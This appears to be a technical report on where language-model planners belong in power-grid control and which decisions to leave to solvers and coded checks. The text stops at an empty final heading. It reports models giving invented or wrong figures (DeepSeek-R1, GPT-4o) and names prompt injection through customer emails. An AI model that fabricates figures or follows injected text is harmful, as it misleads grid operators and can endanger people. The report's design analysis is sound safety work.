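# Language-model planners in critical infrastructure: which decisions to give the model and which to leave to deterministic code

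## How infrastructure is controlled and where a language model could enter

Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment, such as the breakers in an electricity substation or the pumps and valves of a water network. Fixed programs make most of the routine decisions, and human operators make the rest. Since about 2023, a growing body of research has explored the use of large language models, which can read a problem described in ordinary words and write a plan for dealing with it. Designers of such systems must decide which decisions to give the model and which to leave to deterministic code, which always gives the same output for the same input and configuration. Most of the evidence comes from simulated power grids, so the running example here is an electricity network, but water systems and pipelines use much the same control equipment.

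### A feeder and its control layers

The example is a feeder, the branching line that carries power from a substation to the homes and businesses of one district. *Strategic Evaluation of Planning Strategies for LLM Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) simulates a feeder with four branches and forty customers. It may draw at most 1.1 megawatts from the substation, and its voltage must not fall below 0.95 per unit (pu), or 95% of the nominal value, at any point. Late in the simulated afternoon, solar output fades while cooling load stays high. Without intervention, the feeder draws 1.644 megawatts at hour 17 and its lowest voltage drops to 0.9344 pu. Some customers must use less power, and somebody has to work out which ones and by how much.

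The smallest unit of control is a loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), published by the US standards institute NIST, describes a loop with three parts. A sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target (the set point) and computes a correction, and an actuator, such as a valve or breaker, carries out the correction. Loops can be nested, with one supplying the set point for another.

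Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to sort the equipment into levels, from the physical process at 0 to the business network at 5. The table follows the version in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote with eight partner agencies. The feeder column is an illustration.

| Level | Typical equipment | On the feeder | AI uses that CISA lists |
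|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Voltage sensors, switches | Source of training data |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, remote terminal units | Controller that switches a capacitor bank | Small predictive models, for instance to detect anomalies |
| 2: local supervisory | Supervisory control systems, operator screens | Screens that show voltages and breaker positions | Early signs of equipment trouble |
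| 3: site-wide supervisory | Historians (databases of past measurements) | Load records, operating studies | Maintenance prediction, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise | Business IT | Billing, work orders | Workflow optimisation, including language models |

CISA and its partners place predictive models mostly at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the control network. A model that planned the response to hour 17 would sit lower, around level 3, and its decisions would affect equipment down to the switches. The same agencies advise against letting language models make safety decisions, so it matters exactly where the model enters.

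A programmable logic controller is a small industrial computer that runs a stored program of logic, timing and feedback control, usually with little human involvement. It might start a pump when a water tank runs low, or switch in a capacitor bank when a power feeder's voltage drops.

A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system covers a wider area. It collects measurements from scattered sites, displays them in a control centre and carries the operators' commands back. In one of NIST's examples, the control centre polls its field devices every 5 or every 60 seconds. Most intelligent field devices have local programming that lets them act without instructions from the centre, so losing a communication link does not by itself leave the feeder unprotected.

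A safety instrumented system has an even narrower job, which is to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. It has its own sensors, logic and final control elements, and engineers often keep it independent of the ordinary control system so that a failure in the control system cannot disable it. Such systems are typical of refineries and of chemical and nuclear plants. An ordinary electrical feeder has no safety instrumented system in the strict sense. Its nearest equivalent is the protective relay, which signals a breaker to open when the current gets too high.

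### From milliseconds to days

These functions differ more sharply in speed than in level number. Suppose a tree falls across the line. According to GE Grid Solutions, an instantaneous overcurrent relay operates in 0.016 to 0.1 seconds. The breaker then cuts the current, which takes at most 40 to 48 milliseconds for the devices in ABB's *PCD Control Protection Curves*. The line is therefore dead within about 0.15 seconds. SEL, another equipment maker, puts SCADA scans on the order of seconds, so the control centre quite possibly hasn't learned of the fault by then.

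The other control functions are slower. *Electric Grid Control* (Abdallah, 2009) gives 1 to 10 seconds for frequency control on the ties between grid areas, and tens of seconds to an hour for economic dispatch, which decides how much each generator should produce. Utilities can also use software that locates a fault on a feeder, isolates it and restores supply to the healthy sections by another route. In Oracle's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Timeline*, a product manual with indicative timings, the switching sequence starts at around 25 seconds. Automatic voltage control has a deliberate delay so that it doesn't respond to every brief dip. ABB's *Bay control REC670* (2017) shows delay settings of 30 to 180 seconds.

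Other grid decisions are made on slower schedules. US transmission operators must carry out a reliability assessment every 30 minutes, according to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Training slides from ESMAP, the World Bank's energy programme, put operations planning a day ahead and the longest planning studies twenty years ahead. The hour-17 overload belongs with these slower decisions because a load forecast can predict it. A language model typically needs seconds to answer, which is too slow for the relay's work but fast enough for planning an afternoon's demand reductions.

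### Power flow and optimal power flow

Operators cannot determine the effect of a decision from measurements alone. Power in must equal power out at every node of a network, and a change at one customer's connection shifts currents and voltages elsewhere along the line. A power-flow calculation finds the voltage at each point and the flow on each line for a given generation, load and network layout. NERC (2017), which develops North America's grid reliability standards, describes two related programs. A state estimator combines a network model with live measurements to calculate the present voltages. Contingency analysis starts from that estimate, or from a power-flow case, and predicts conditions after a particular failure, such as the loss of a line.

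In optimal power flow, the engineer states an objective and the limits, and the software searches for the settings that best meet the objective within those limits. For the feeder, a power flow can calculate the voltage at the end of a branch if ten particular households cut their demand by a fifth, while an optimal power flow can find the smallest total cut that brings every voltage back above 0.95 pu. Programs that do either job are solvers, meaning trusted numerical software that simulates a physical system or optimises its operation.

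Operators already rely on both kinds and could hardly do without them. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) describes the routine: engineers set up a case, run the solver, look for violated limits, try other scenarios and turn the output into a report. SEL points out that when a utility could move part of a feeder to another supply, there may be several ways to do it, each with its own sequence of switching steps, and that human dispatchers cannot practically check the loading for all of them beforehand.

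People still make the final decision on much of this. *Documenting Real time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020), from the US regional reliability organisation ReliabilityFirst, treats the half-hourly assessment as a human evaluation of the output of the state estimator and the contingency analysis. A language model would thus enter a control room where software already does the calculation and people make the judgements. It is much easier to justify using one for the judgements than for the calculation.

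### What a language model does when it writes a plan

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token; the software picks one, appends it and repeats the step. The probability of a whole text w₁ … w_T is therefore the product of the terms p(w_t | w₁ … w_{t−1}), one for each position t. The model generates a plan for the feeder in the same way as any other text. If the plan names the households at the far end of a branch, those words were a likely continuation given the request and the training material, and the model may not have calculated any voltages. Rojas and colleagues stress that this kind of training does not enforce physical laws, and that a number from a solver and a number from the model's own text look equally fluent.

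Two identical requests can also produce different plans. Some of this variation is deliberate, because developers usually build in some randomness when the software picks a token. A setting called temperature controls how much, and at temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token. Even then, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, the same prompt can yield different text depending on whether the server processes it alone or together with other requests.

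The same prompt can produce different text because computers round intermediate results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digits of the sum. Servers process requests from many users in batches for efficiency, and the size of the batch can change the order of addition. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model picks, and all the later text then builds on that choice. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work at Thinking Machines Lab, attributes the problem to this dependence on the batch; for a given batch, the calculation can be repeatable. The plan for the feeder may therefore depend on other users' requests to the same server at the same moment. Engineers can remove the effect. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which otherwise argues against deterministic inference, reports custom low-level routines that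 make outputs identical to the last bit across repeated runs and changing batches.

Tool calling lets a language model use a solver instead of doing the calculation itself. The model writes a structured request, typically in JSON, a text format of named fields, that specifies the tool and the values to pass to it. An ordinary program reads the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's text, and the model continues from there. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes a control-room assistant that works on a simulated copy of the Greek transmission network. The assistant's model may write only two kinds of message, a tool request or a final answer. Across 590 benchmark runs, the main model chose the right tool 96.5% of the time. That accuracy is good, but errors can still enter through the choice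 of tool, even if the tool itself is sound.

### Four arrangements

In its most limited role at hour 17, a model only advises a person. It reads the forecast and the alarms and recommends asking the customers on the most heavily loaded branch to cut back. An operator decides whether to act and carries out any action. The model can affect the equipment only through the operator, who cannot tell whether a figure is sound or invented without running the solver.

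In the tool-calling arrangement, the model can itself request that power-flow run for the forecast hour and base its answer on the resulting voltages. Mylonas and colleagues let tools that only calculate run freely, but require an operator's approval for tools that have effects outside the conversation, such as sending a notification or changing a setting.

In a policy declaration, the model states in a fixed format how to handle the problem, and deterministic code called the executor turns that statement into a schedule or commands. In the feeder simulation, the model might declare that the executor should use the search method, target high-load customers, compare four candidates and not replan. The search executor then constructs candidate schedules, runs each through a power flow on the forecast and keeps the one with the lowest predicted cost. De Curtò and de Zarzà do not allow free text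 to become a kilowatt command. The model still chooses the policy, though, and the executor will carry it out even if it is a bad choice.

Finally, the model can issue the commands itself. *PowerAtlas* (2026) comes close to this with a model that schedules power generation and computing jobs together. The model writes 24 hourly values for every adjustable generating unit, and no solver corrects them as it writes. In *FLARE*, Subrahmanyam and Choudhary (2026) tested direct action on simulated feeders after a fault, using five models that gathered evidence, evaluated switches and performed the restoration steps. They scored each attempt by its regret, which is how much worse it did than the best available choice in the same scenario. Over 78,750 episodes every model had a median regret of zero, so each matched the best available choice at least half the time. But even the model that did best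 in the worst twentieth of cases had a regret of at least 0.814 there on the normalised scale. Those cases matter more to a grid operator than the median, and the two researchers call for external safety checks.

These arrangements describe where the model's text ends and other machinery takes over, but they do not by themselves determine how much autonomy the whole system has. A declared policy that an executor carries out immediately and without supervision may well be riskier than a direct command that waits for an operator's approval.

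### Deterministic does not mean correct

Much of the appeal of these designs rests on the word "deterministic", which is easy to overinterpret. Mylonas and colleagues use it to mean that identical inputs and configuration produce identical outputs, which does not imply that the inputs are certain. If the utility's records show a switch on the feeder as closed when a repair crew has left it open, the power flow calculation will return the same wrong voltages every time anyone runs it. Engineers call a difference between the real system and the data or equations in the code a model mismatch.

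Grid operators had to judge when to trust their data and state estimates long before language models existed. FERC and ERO Enterprise's *Real time Assessments* (2021), slides from the US federal energy regulator and the grid reliability organisations, includes questions for operators about how they identify stale data, how they tell a data error from a model error, and when they can no longer rely on the state estimator's solution.

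In de Curtò and de Zarzà's feeder simulation, adding noise to the load forecast worsened the results of all four coded executors, although their code stayed the same. The score adds up overload, low voltage and curtailed energy, so lower is better. It rose by roughly 225 points per unit of noise for the executor that divides the task among the branches, and by roughly 1,380 for the search executor, which had been the best of the four in the baseline runs. The search executor's score rose the most, probably because it uses the forecast to compare its candidates. The simulation covered only one feeder, with three runs per noise level, so the ranking of the executors is less certain than the finding that noise worsened their results.

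Likewise, routines that make a language model's output identical to the last bit would reproduce its bad plans exactly. A model whose wording varies from run to run may do no harm if every version leads to an acceptable schedule. Determinism does make it possible to retrace an error, because an engineer who doubts the voltage on the feeder can run the same calculation on the same data, get the same wrong answer, and follow it back to the switch that somebody left open.

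## Sorting decisions between the model and code

Responding to the hour-17 overload means deciding which customers to ask for a reduction, how many kilowatts to request from each, when to start, and what to do if too few of them respond. A solver can calculate the number of kilowatts from a network model and a forecast. The choice of customers may depend on a letter in which the utility promised never to cut off a household with a home dialysis machine. A designer who asks whether "the planner" should be a language model is treating these two decisions as one, but they probably need different answers.

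### Six questions about each decision

The deadline comes first because it alone can rule out the model, as it does for the relay. A long deadline is not a reason to choose the model, though, because code can use the extra time too.

The designer should then ask how much harm a wrong answer would do and whether anyone could reverse it. An unnecessary request to turn down the air conditioning annoys people, but the utility can cancel it. Energising a line while a crew is working on it can kill someone immediately. Many errors fall in between. An overloaded transformer, for example, recovers if an operator notices in time but otherwise ages faster or fails.

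If a solver can compute the answer, a language model is worth using only if it adds something the solver lacks. For example, an optimal power flow already calculates how much to cut demand on the feeder, and a model's fluent writing doesn't improve that number.

Code can sometimes check an answer that it has no good way to compute. For example, it may be unable to generate a good switching sequence but still able to simulate each step of a proposed one. Where code can neither generate nor check an answer, as with the tone of a letter to customers, a person has to read the result.

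The case for using a language model is strongest when the input is ordinary language, such as phone calls from field crews, customer emails, and exceptions in the small print of contracts. Conventional programs handle this material badly, and operators who have to type it into forms lose time and make mistakes.

Finally, people with the authority to set priorities should settle the objective before a solver or a model is used, because a solver needs a quantity to minimise. If the utility has never decided whether to spare households before shops, the solver cannot make that choice, and a language model asked for "a fair plan" will make it through its choice of words. A model can help by drafting the options.

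### Eight decisions

The table applies these questions to eight common decisions. The ratings and the allocation are this report's synthesis, and engineers at a utility might well fill in some cells differently. In a demand-response campaign, a utility asks or pays customers to use less power for a few hours. Alarm triage means sorting incoming alarms by urgency.

| Decision | Deadline | Harm, and can anyone undo it? | Can a solver or fixed rule compute it? | Can code check a proposal? | Input in words? | Objective settled? | Suggested allocation |
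|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay tripping | Under 0.1 s | Severe; no | Yes | No time to | No | Yes | Code alone |
| Voltage regulation | Seconds to minutes | Moderate; usually | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Code alone |
| Economic dispatch | Tens of seconds to an hour | Mostly financial; at the next run | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Solver; a model may explain the result |
| Switching plan for maintenance | Hours to days | Severe if crews are exposed; no | Partly | Electrical effects yes, crew positions only from records | Partly | Mostly | Model proposes, code checks, operator approves |
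| Demand-response campaign | Hours | Discomfort or overload; usually | Amounts yes, priorities no | Load and voltage yes, fairness no | Partly | Often not | People set priorities, model declares a policy, code sets amounts |
| Alarm triage | Seconds to minutes | Severe if an alarm disappears; sometimes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Code fixes priorities, model groups and explains |
| Restoration after a blackout | Minutes to hours | Severe, including a second collapse; sometimes | Partly | Each step, if the data are current | Partly | Partly | Operator decides, code checks each step, model collates field reports |
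| Report drafting | Hours to days | Low after review; yes | No | Figures yes, wording no | Yes | Mostly | Model drafts, code supplies figures, a person signs |

A short deadline or the potential for serious harm is enough to rule out a model, so no amount of skill with language would justify replacing the relay with one. Voltage regulation and dispatch go to code because existing software already does them and their input is numerical.

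Alarm triage is the least certain row. A storm can set off far more alarms than one person can read, and a model that groups those with a common cause could save minutes. But a model that moves an important alarm to the bottom of the list has in effect made a safety decision, even if its assigned job is only to organize the display. CISA and its partner agencies also warn that false alarms from AI distract operators and can lead to further human error. The model should therefore be able to add groupings and explanations but not hide or downgrade any alarm.

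### Plans that are hard to find and easy to check

Suppose the feeder had twenty switches, each open or closed. They would allow 2²⁰ layouts, a little over a million, and six switching operations could be ordered in 720 ways. An engineer cannot examine all these possibilities by hand, but checking one plan takes only six power-flow calculations, one after each operation. Because rejecting a bad plan takes so little computation, the source of the proposals doesn't have to be reliable. A language model given the crew's notes may suggest plans that a plain search would miss or would have no basis for ranking higher.

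If a fraction p of the model's proposals is good and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one good plan in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that is right 30% of the time would therefore have an 83% chance of producing at least one good plan in five attempts. The real chance is lower because attempts are not fully independent, and errors in interpreting the problem tend to recur from one attempt to the next.

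The check can also make mistakes. Suppose it passes every good plan but lets through a fraction f of the bad ones. The share of bad plans among those it accepts is then

(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f).

If 30% of the model's plans are good, and the check accepts every good plan and 2% of bad ones, about 4.5% of the accepted plans are bad. Raising the share of good plans to 90% brings that down to 0.2%, so a better model still helps even with the same check. Unlimited retries are dangerous. If no good plan exists and the software lets the model try fifty times, the chance that it accepts a bad plan is about 64%, assuming each attempt has an independent 2% chance of passing. Designers should cap the number of attempts and have the software call an operator when it reaches the cap.

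The bad plans that pass will probably be those with faults the check doesn't cover, rather than a random 2%. A power-flow calculation can't detect a crew on a line unless somebody has entered the crew in the data. A plan can also satisfy every limit and still be poor. For example, disconnecting an entire branch would eliminate its low voltage but leave everyone who lives there without power. The designer can catch some of these cases by comparing the plan's drawbacks with those of an alternative produced by simple code, if somebody has decided which drawbacks to count.

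Sometimes code can search well enough by repeated checking, without a model. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes a language-model agent that studies requests to connect new generators or large loads to a grid. One of its tools finds the most power that a connection point can accept. The code tests the middle of the range, discards the half that cannot contain the limit, and repeats until the interval is narrower than 1 megawatt. A range of 0 to 500 megawatts takes eight or nine tests. The method assumes that if 40 megawatts is too much, every larger amount is too, so the code checks for contradictions and switches to a coarse scan of the whole range if it finds one.

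### The verdict of nine agencies

In voluntary joint guidance published in December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies wrote that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and that a model can fabricate plausible but false data, which would mislead the people who rely on it. The agencies report no failure rate, so their conclusion rests on the judgement of security specialists rather than on measurement.

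The verdict's scope depends on the word "safety", which the agencies use to mean the physical safety of people and property. A relay trip is plainly a safety decision in that sense, and so is a switching step near a crew, but the monthly outage report is not. The demand-response campaign is harder to classify, since too small a reduction could overload equipment, but relays and operators could still act before anyone was injured. A cautious utility would treat the choice of customers as a planning decision and the limit on the transformer's load as a safety decision, and would keep the limit in code.

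The agencies also advise owners to check whether an established capability meets their needs before pursuing anything more complex and novel, and to compare the options on security, performance, complexity, cost and effect on safety. In a fictional example, a company considers using AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and would call the project a success if downtime fell by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The main risk is that someone replaces a part too early, which is among the mildest errors in operational technology. On the feeder, the same exercise would begin with a load forecast and an optimal power flow, and a language model would be justified only if it could do something that those two cannot. The NSA (2025), one of the nine agencies, summarizes the advice as integrating AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks.

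Two other recommendations affect the design of a hybrid. The first is that owners should limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and make sure that traditional automation or manual operation can take over. The second is that they should prefer designs that push data out of the control network, so that the AI has no standing access to the network. An advisory model can easily work this way, but a planner that sends policy declarations to an executor needs some path back into the network, which the designer has to keep narrow.

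### What the standards demand

Functional-safety standards require evidence that is very hard to produce for a language model. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems. Engineers who follow it identify a hazard, define the function that protects against it and assign that function one of four safety integrity levels. For a protective function that rarely has to act, level 1 means an average probability of dangerous failure between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 each time it is needed. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so the range for level 4 is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. The engineers must also document how they specified, wrote and verified the software. IEC 61511 applies the same approach to safety instrumented systems in process plants.

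Both standards first appeared long before large language models. ISO and IEC addressed the gap in 2024 with a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which offers guidance but sets no requirements. It covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. The second case is much closer to the hybrids here, in which engineers certify the code that guards the feeder and keep the language model outside the certified part. CISA and its partners caution that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires, and that current international AI standards mostly suit ordinary IT.

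### What EU law counts as a safety component

The EU's AI Act sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. Systems intended as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity are classed as high-risk. According to the Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector*, high-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data governance, technical documentation and record keeping, and their providers must run a quality management system.

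Almost everything therefore depends on what counts as a safety component, and the law on that point changed in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) defines a safety function as one the provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of matters such as optimisation, efficiency or convenience do not qualify. But a further paragraph overrides that exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, so a vendor cannot avoid the rules merely by calling a planner an optimiser.

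A system must meet two other conditions to count as high-risk. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, the system must concern the management and operation of the infrastructure, and the organisation that deploys it must be a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same software could therefore be high-risk at one utility but not at a smaller one.

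The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives worked examples that clarify the boundary but don't fully settle it. The Commission counts a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown. It exempts demand forecasts where separate systems handle the core safety functions, and warnings that let an operator prevent an outage. It also exempts a system that detects anomalies "so that they are checked by the human operator", which sounds very similar to the high-risk example. The distinction seems to be how directly a critical function depends on the output, and competent lawyers could easily disagree about whether alarm triage is high-risk.

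A demand-reduction planner on the feeder would probably stay outside the high-risk class if relays and coded limits protected the network independently of it. The case for exemption would weaken if the utility removed one of those protections because the planner seemed reliable. Designers therefore have a modest legal reason, in addition to the engineering reasons, to keep protection in separate code.

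These duties do not apply yet. The European Union has moved their starting date to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and to 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in products covered by EU product-safety laws. High-risk systems already on the market or in service by then come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private utility that installed a planner in November 2027 and left its design alone might therefore avoid the high-risk duties for years.

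### Designs that put the model at the centre

Some researchers would give the model a much larger role. In *Grid-Agent*, Zhang, Saber and colleagues (2025) argue that rule-based systems and numerical optimisation often struggle with the scale and variability of modern grids, with their many small generators and electric vehicles. They propose a team of language-model agents for grid control. *PowerGraph-LLM* goes further and has the language model itself solve the optimal power flow problem, reportedly with reliable results.

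Grid-Mind is the most instructive of these designs because Shamseldein calls the language model the central decision-making entity but does not let it make the most important decision. The system addresses delays in connecting projects to US grids. By 2023, more than 2,600 gigawatts of generation and storage were waiting for permission to connect, and the average study had lengthened from 2.1 to 5.0 years. A developer using Grid-Mind describes a project in plain language. The model extracts the location, size in megawatts and type of equipment, then chooses among eleven tools, which it may call in up to five rounds.

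Code carries out the assessment. It runs a power flow with the project connected and requires voltages between 0.95 and 1.05 pu and line loadings within their ratings. It then removes one component at a time and repeats the calculation with looser emergency limits. Solar farms and other equipment that connects through power electronics may need further dynamic tests. A program called the violation inspector compares the results with the limits. Only the solver and the inspector determine whether the project is approved or rejected. The model is central to the conversation and the workflow, and it explains these decisions and suggests remedies.

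Shamseldein had good reason for the restriction, because a sound solver offers no protection if the model can answer without using it. When asked how large a load one point on a test network could take, DeepSeek-R1, one of the models he tried, answered about 127 megawatts without calling the search tool. The verified limit was 3.9 megawatts.

He added three defences. Instructions in the prompt forbid invented figures, although a model can ignore them. A deterministic filter recognises questions about capacity and sends them to the search tool, bypassing the model. A scanner checks the finished answer for unsupported figures and appends a warning if it finds any. His test of the filter and scanner is inconclusive, because the two models still called the tool on all eight capacity questions and fabricated nothing when both were switched off. Answers did come much faster with both switched on,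 averaging 28 seconds instead of 94 for DeepSeek-R1.

The benchmark's incomplete requests give less dramatic but better evidence for moving decisions into code. Fifteen requests lacked a location, a size or a type of equipment, and the agent should have asked for the missing detail. At first it did so for only 2 of the 15. Shamseldein then tightened a coded rule that checks for missing fields before the model sees the request, and the agent handled all 15 correctly. A program can easily check whether a request is complete, and the earlier errors came mainly from leaving too much of that decision to the model.

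On eight load requests that did contain all the necessary information, the agent chose the right tool in only five, and Shamseldein attributes most errors of this kind to the cautious policy on clarification. Across all 50 scenarios, it chose correctly 84% of the time. The policy seems worthwhile here because an unnecessary question takes a minute, whereas an assessment based on a guessed location may waste weeks. The evidence is still thin, since Shamseldein ran his own scenarios on a 118-node test network, without independent examiners and without comparing the numerical results with a utility's reference studies.

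### Could a better model replace the outside check?

Grid-Mind's figures come from models released in 2024 and early 2025, which stronger models have since replaced. An optimist could argue that newer models will stop making these errors. A capable enough planner would call the solver unprompted, notice a missing field and refuse an unsafe plan, so coded checks would only add delay and needless questions. The optimist can also point out that code is sometimes wrong. If a crew's note records an open switch but the database lists it as closed, a model that has read the note has more accurate information about the network than a check that relies on the database.

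That last point is a strong one, but it supports correcting the database more than removing the check. In *From Craft to Constitution*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) argue that rules which depend on an agent's own probabilistic logic can be subverted, and that a deterministic governor outside the model should enforce them. Theirs is a perspective paper with no grid experiment, but the argument is still a good one for a utility, whose planner might read emails from strangers. An email can contain text written to steer the model, an attack known as prompt injection. Such text would not change a voltage limit set in separate code, but it could mislead the model, and a model that reads instructions well is not obviously harder to mislead.

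It is also hard to prove that a language model is reliable enough. If a system passes n representative tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is roughly 3/n, so a system with a perfect score on 50 scenarios could still have a failure rate of 6%. Showing a rate below 1 in 100, the threshold for safety integrity level 2, would take about 300 flawless tests, and level 3 would take about 3,000. The tests would also have to resemble the rare emergencies in which failure matters, and an update to the model would put the earlier results in doubt. Engineers who certify conventional code can inspect its logic as well as test it, but they have no comparably mature way to inspect a language model.

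Grid operators already use both skilled dispatchers and protective relays because the two fail for different reasons. If a planner produced a dangerous plan once in 1,000 cases and an independent check missed one dangerous plan in 100, a dangerous plan would get through once in 100,000 cases. The benefit shrinks if the planner and the check rely on the same faulty switch record, so independent measurements matter as much as independent code.

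Better models should still change how decisions are divided between the model and code. They will propose fewer plans that the check rejects, and they may take on more of the work with field reports and contracts. A utility could also let a strong model dispute a check but not overrule it. In the open-switch case, the model would flag the conflict between the crew's note and the database, an operator would confirm the switch's position and correct the record, and the code would run the power flow again.

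## Why simulation and optimisation stay outside the model

When a planner proposes a schedule for hour 17, the system must check whether the voltage at the end of each branch would stay above 0.95 pu. A language model can write out the equations for this, and a strong one can sometimes solve them correctly. Designers still use a solver, and an example line short enough to calculate by hand helps to explain why.

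### A line with ten nodes

Imagine a single line with ten nodes in a row, each drawing the same power, 0.411 MW in total. Engineers convert power to per-unit form by dividing it by a base, here 1 megavolt-ampere, so each node draws 0.0411 pu. Every segment of the line has a resistance r of 0.022 pu, and the voltage at the head is 1.0 pu. A simplified form of the power-flow equations gives the voltage at each node from the voltage at the one before it:

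V(next)² = V² − 2(rP + xQ)

P is the power flowing through the segment. Q is the reactive power, which moves back and forth between source and load without doing useful work. x is the segment's reactance, its opposition to changes in the current. The loads here draw no reactive power, so xQ is zero.

The first segment carries power for all ten nodes, the next for nine, and so on down to the last, which carries power for one. The flows therefore add up to (10 + 9 + … + 1) × 0.0411 = 2.2605 pu. Subtracting 2 × 0.022 × 2.2605 from 1 gives a squared voltage of 0.9005 at the last node, so the voltage there is about 0.949 pu. This is just under the floor, so the utility has to act.

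A 2% error in the load is enough to reverse the verdict, and with 5% less load the end voltage would be about 0.952 pu and the line would pass. An engineer could also reverse the verdict by assuming that the voltage itself, rather than its square, falls by rP in each segment. That shortcut is usually harmless when voltages are close to 1.0, but here it gives 0.9503 pu. The simplified equation isn't exact either, because it ignores the power that the line loses as heat. Including that loss lowers the end voltage to about 0.948 pu.

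### Text prediction and physical laws

A power-flow solver checks its answer against the network's equations, which a language model does not do when it predicts the next token. The solver starts with a guess at every voltage, calculates the power those voltages would imply at each node, and compares it with the power that customers and generators there actually draw or supply. It adjusts the voltages until the differences, called residuals, are all close to zero, so a finished solution satisfies the equations to within a known tolerance.

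*Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?* (Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on optimal power flow without tools. The models met 55 to 60% of the constraints almost regardless of their size, but results differed sharply between types of constraint. On a 14-node network, one reasoning model kept every generator within its limits and 98.7% of the voltages in range, yet power balanced at only 7.5% of the nodes, and at 6.25% after further training with a reward for meeting constraints. A model can satisfy a range by picking a typical value for each quantity separately, whereas power balance depends on all the values together.

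Those models are small, but larger ones have also struggled with very small networks. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (Chen, Huang and Sun, 2026) tested three models on 50 problems on a three-node network. The best combination of model and prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a plain description of the problem, came within 5% of the right answer in 54% of cases and within 1% in 10%. Gemini did worse when the prompt gave a numbered procedure and asked it to show every iteration, coming within 5% in only 16% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came within 5% in 38% of cases with every prompt format.

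More recent models do better on harder questions. *PS-HalluBench* (Chowdhury, Rahman and Li, 2026) tested ten models, without tools, on 200 deliberately difficult questions about power systems. GPT-5.4 did best in every category. It got 60% of the numerical problems right and 62.5% of the questions about which operating limits a network violated, with a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points because each category had only 40 questions. It took a median of 193 seconds to answer a question about limits. Later models will presumably score higher, but a planner that compares hundreds of candidate schedules could not spend three minutes on each.

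Current models look far more capable when they can write a program instead of answering directly. In *Training Numerical Intelligence via Auto-Diagnosis and Skill Discovery*, Chen and Yin (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8 write power-flow solvers without access to existing ones, though the models could test their code on practice cases. On 10,000 hidden cases from a 118-node network, the average residual was around one billionth, and the programs did about as well on a 500-node network. The models' first attempts were already very accurate, and Chen and Yin's method for diagnosing and improving the code reduced the error further.

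This result weakens any claim that language models cannot handle the mathematics, but not the argument for external solvers, because the finished program did the arithmetic, in the same way for every case. Engineers could freeze, inspect and test such a program as they would one written by a person. They would probably still prefer a solver with years of use behind it. The main test also covered only cases that had a solution, and operators need to know how their software behaves when there is none.

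### Numbers that look right

Rojas and colleagues give an example of a wrong number that is hard to notice. They asked GPT-4o for four properties of three electrical loads connected in parallel. The model correctly gave the active power as 900 watts, the apparent power as 913.2 volt-amperes and the power factor as 0.9855. It gave the reactive power as 100 volt-amperes reactive (var). But apparent power squared equals active power squared plus reactive power squared, so the reactive power calculated from the model's own figures is 154.7 var.

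The wrong figure is presented in the same wording and layout as the three right ones. When the prompt included two solved examples, the model gave 154.7, but a single problem cannot show how often examples help. An engineer who remembers the formula can catch the error in a minute, but a dispatcher with a list of cuts for forty customers would have to run a power flow to know whether they were enough, so the model's calculation would save no work.

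### What a solver returns besides the answer

Suppose the utility has promised to spare so many customers that no permitted cut can raise the feeder's voltage above the minimum. For a linear problem, an optimisation solver can prove that no solution exists and return the status "infeasible". The full power-flow equations are nonlinear, so failure to find a solution is weaker evidence that none exists, but the solver still reports that it did not converge. After either message, the operator can relax a promise or find another source of supply. A language model can produce a schedule even when no workable one exists.

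Models also tend to answer when they lack the information to do so. Across the ten models that Chowdhury and colleagues tested, 77.9% of answers were correct when the question contained enough information, but the models declined only 41.4% of the time when it did not. GPT-5.4 scored 87.5% on the two types of question combined, so this weakness seems to be shrinking faster than the numerical one.

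A solver's result is also easier to reproduce. Section 1 described how a last-digit difference in a sum can change one token and then all the text after it. A solver's rounding errors rarely grow this way, because each iteration measures the remaining residual and corrects it. Results from two computers may differ in the twelfth digit, but the voltages are the same for every practical purpose. An investigator who reran a language model instead of a solver might get a different figure each time and would have no intermediate residuals to examine.

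### The solver-grounded rule

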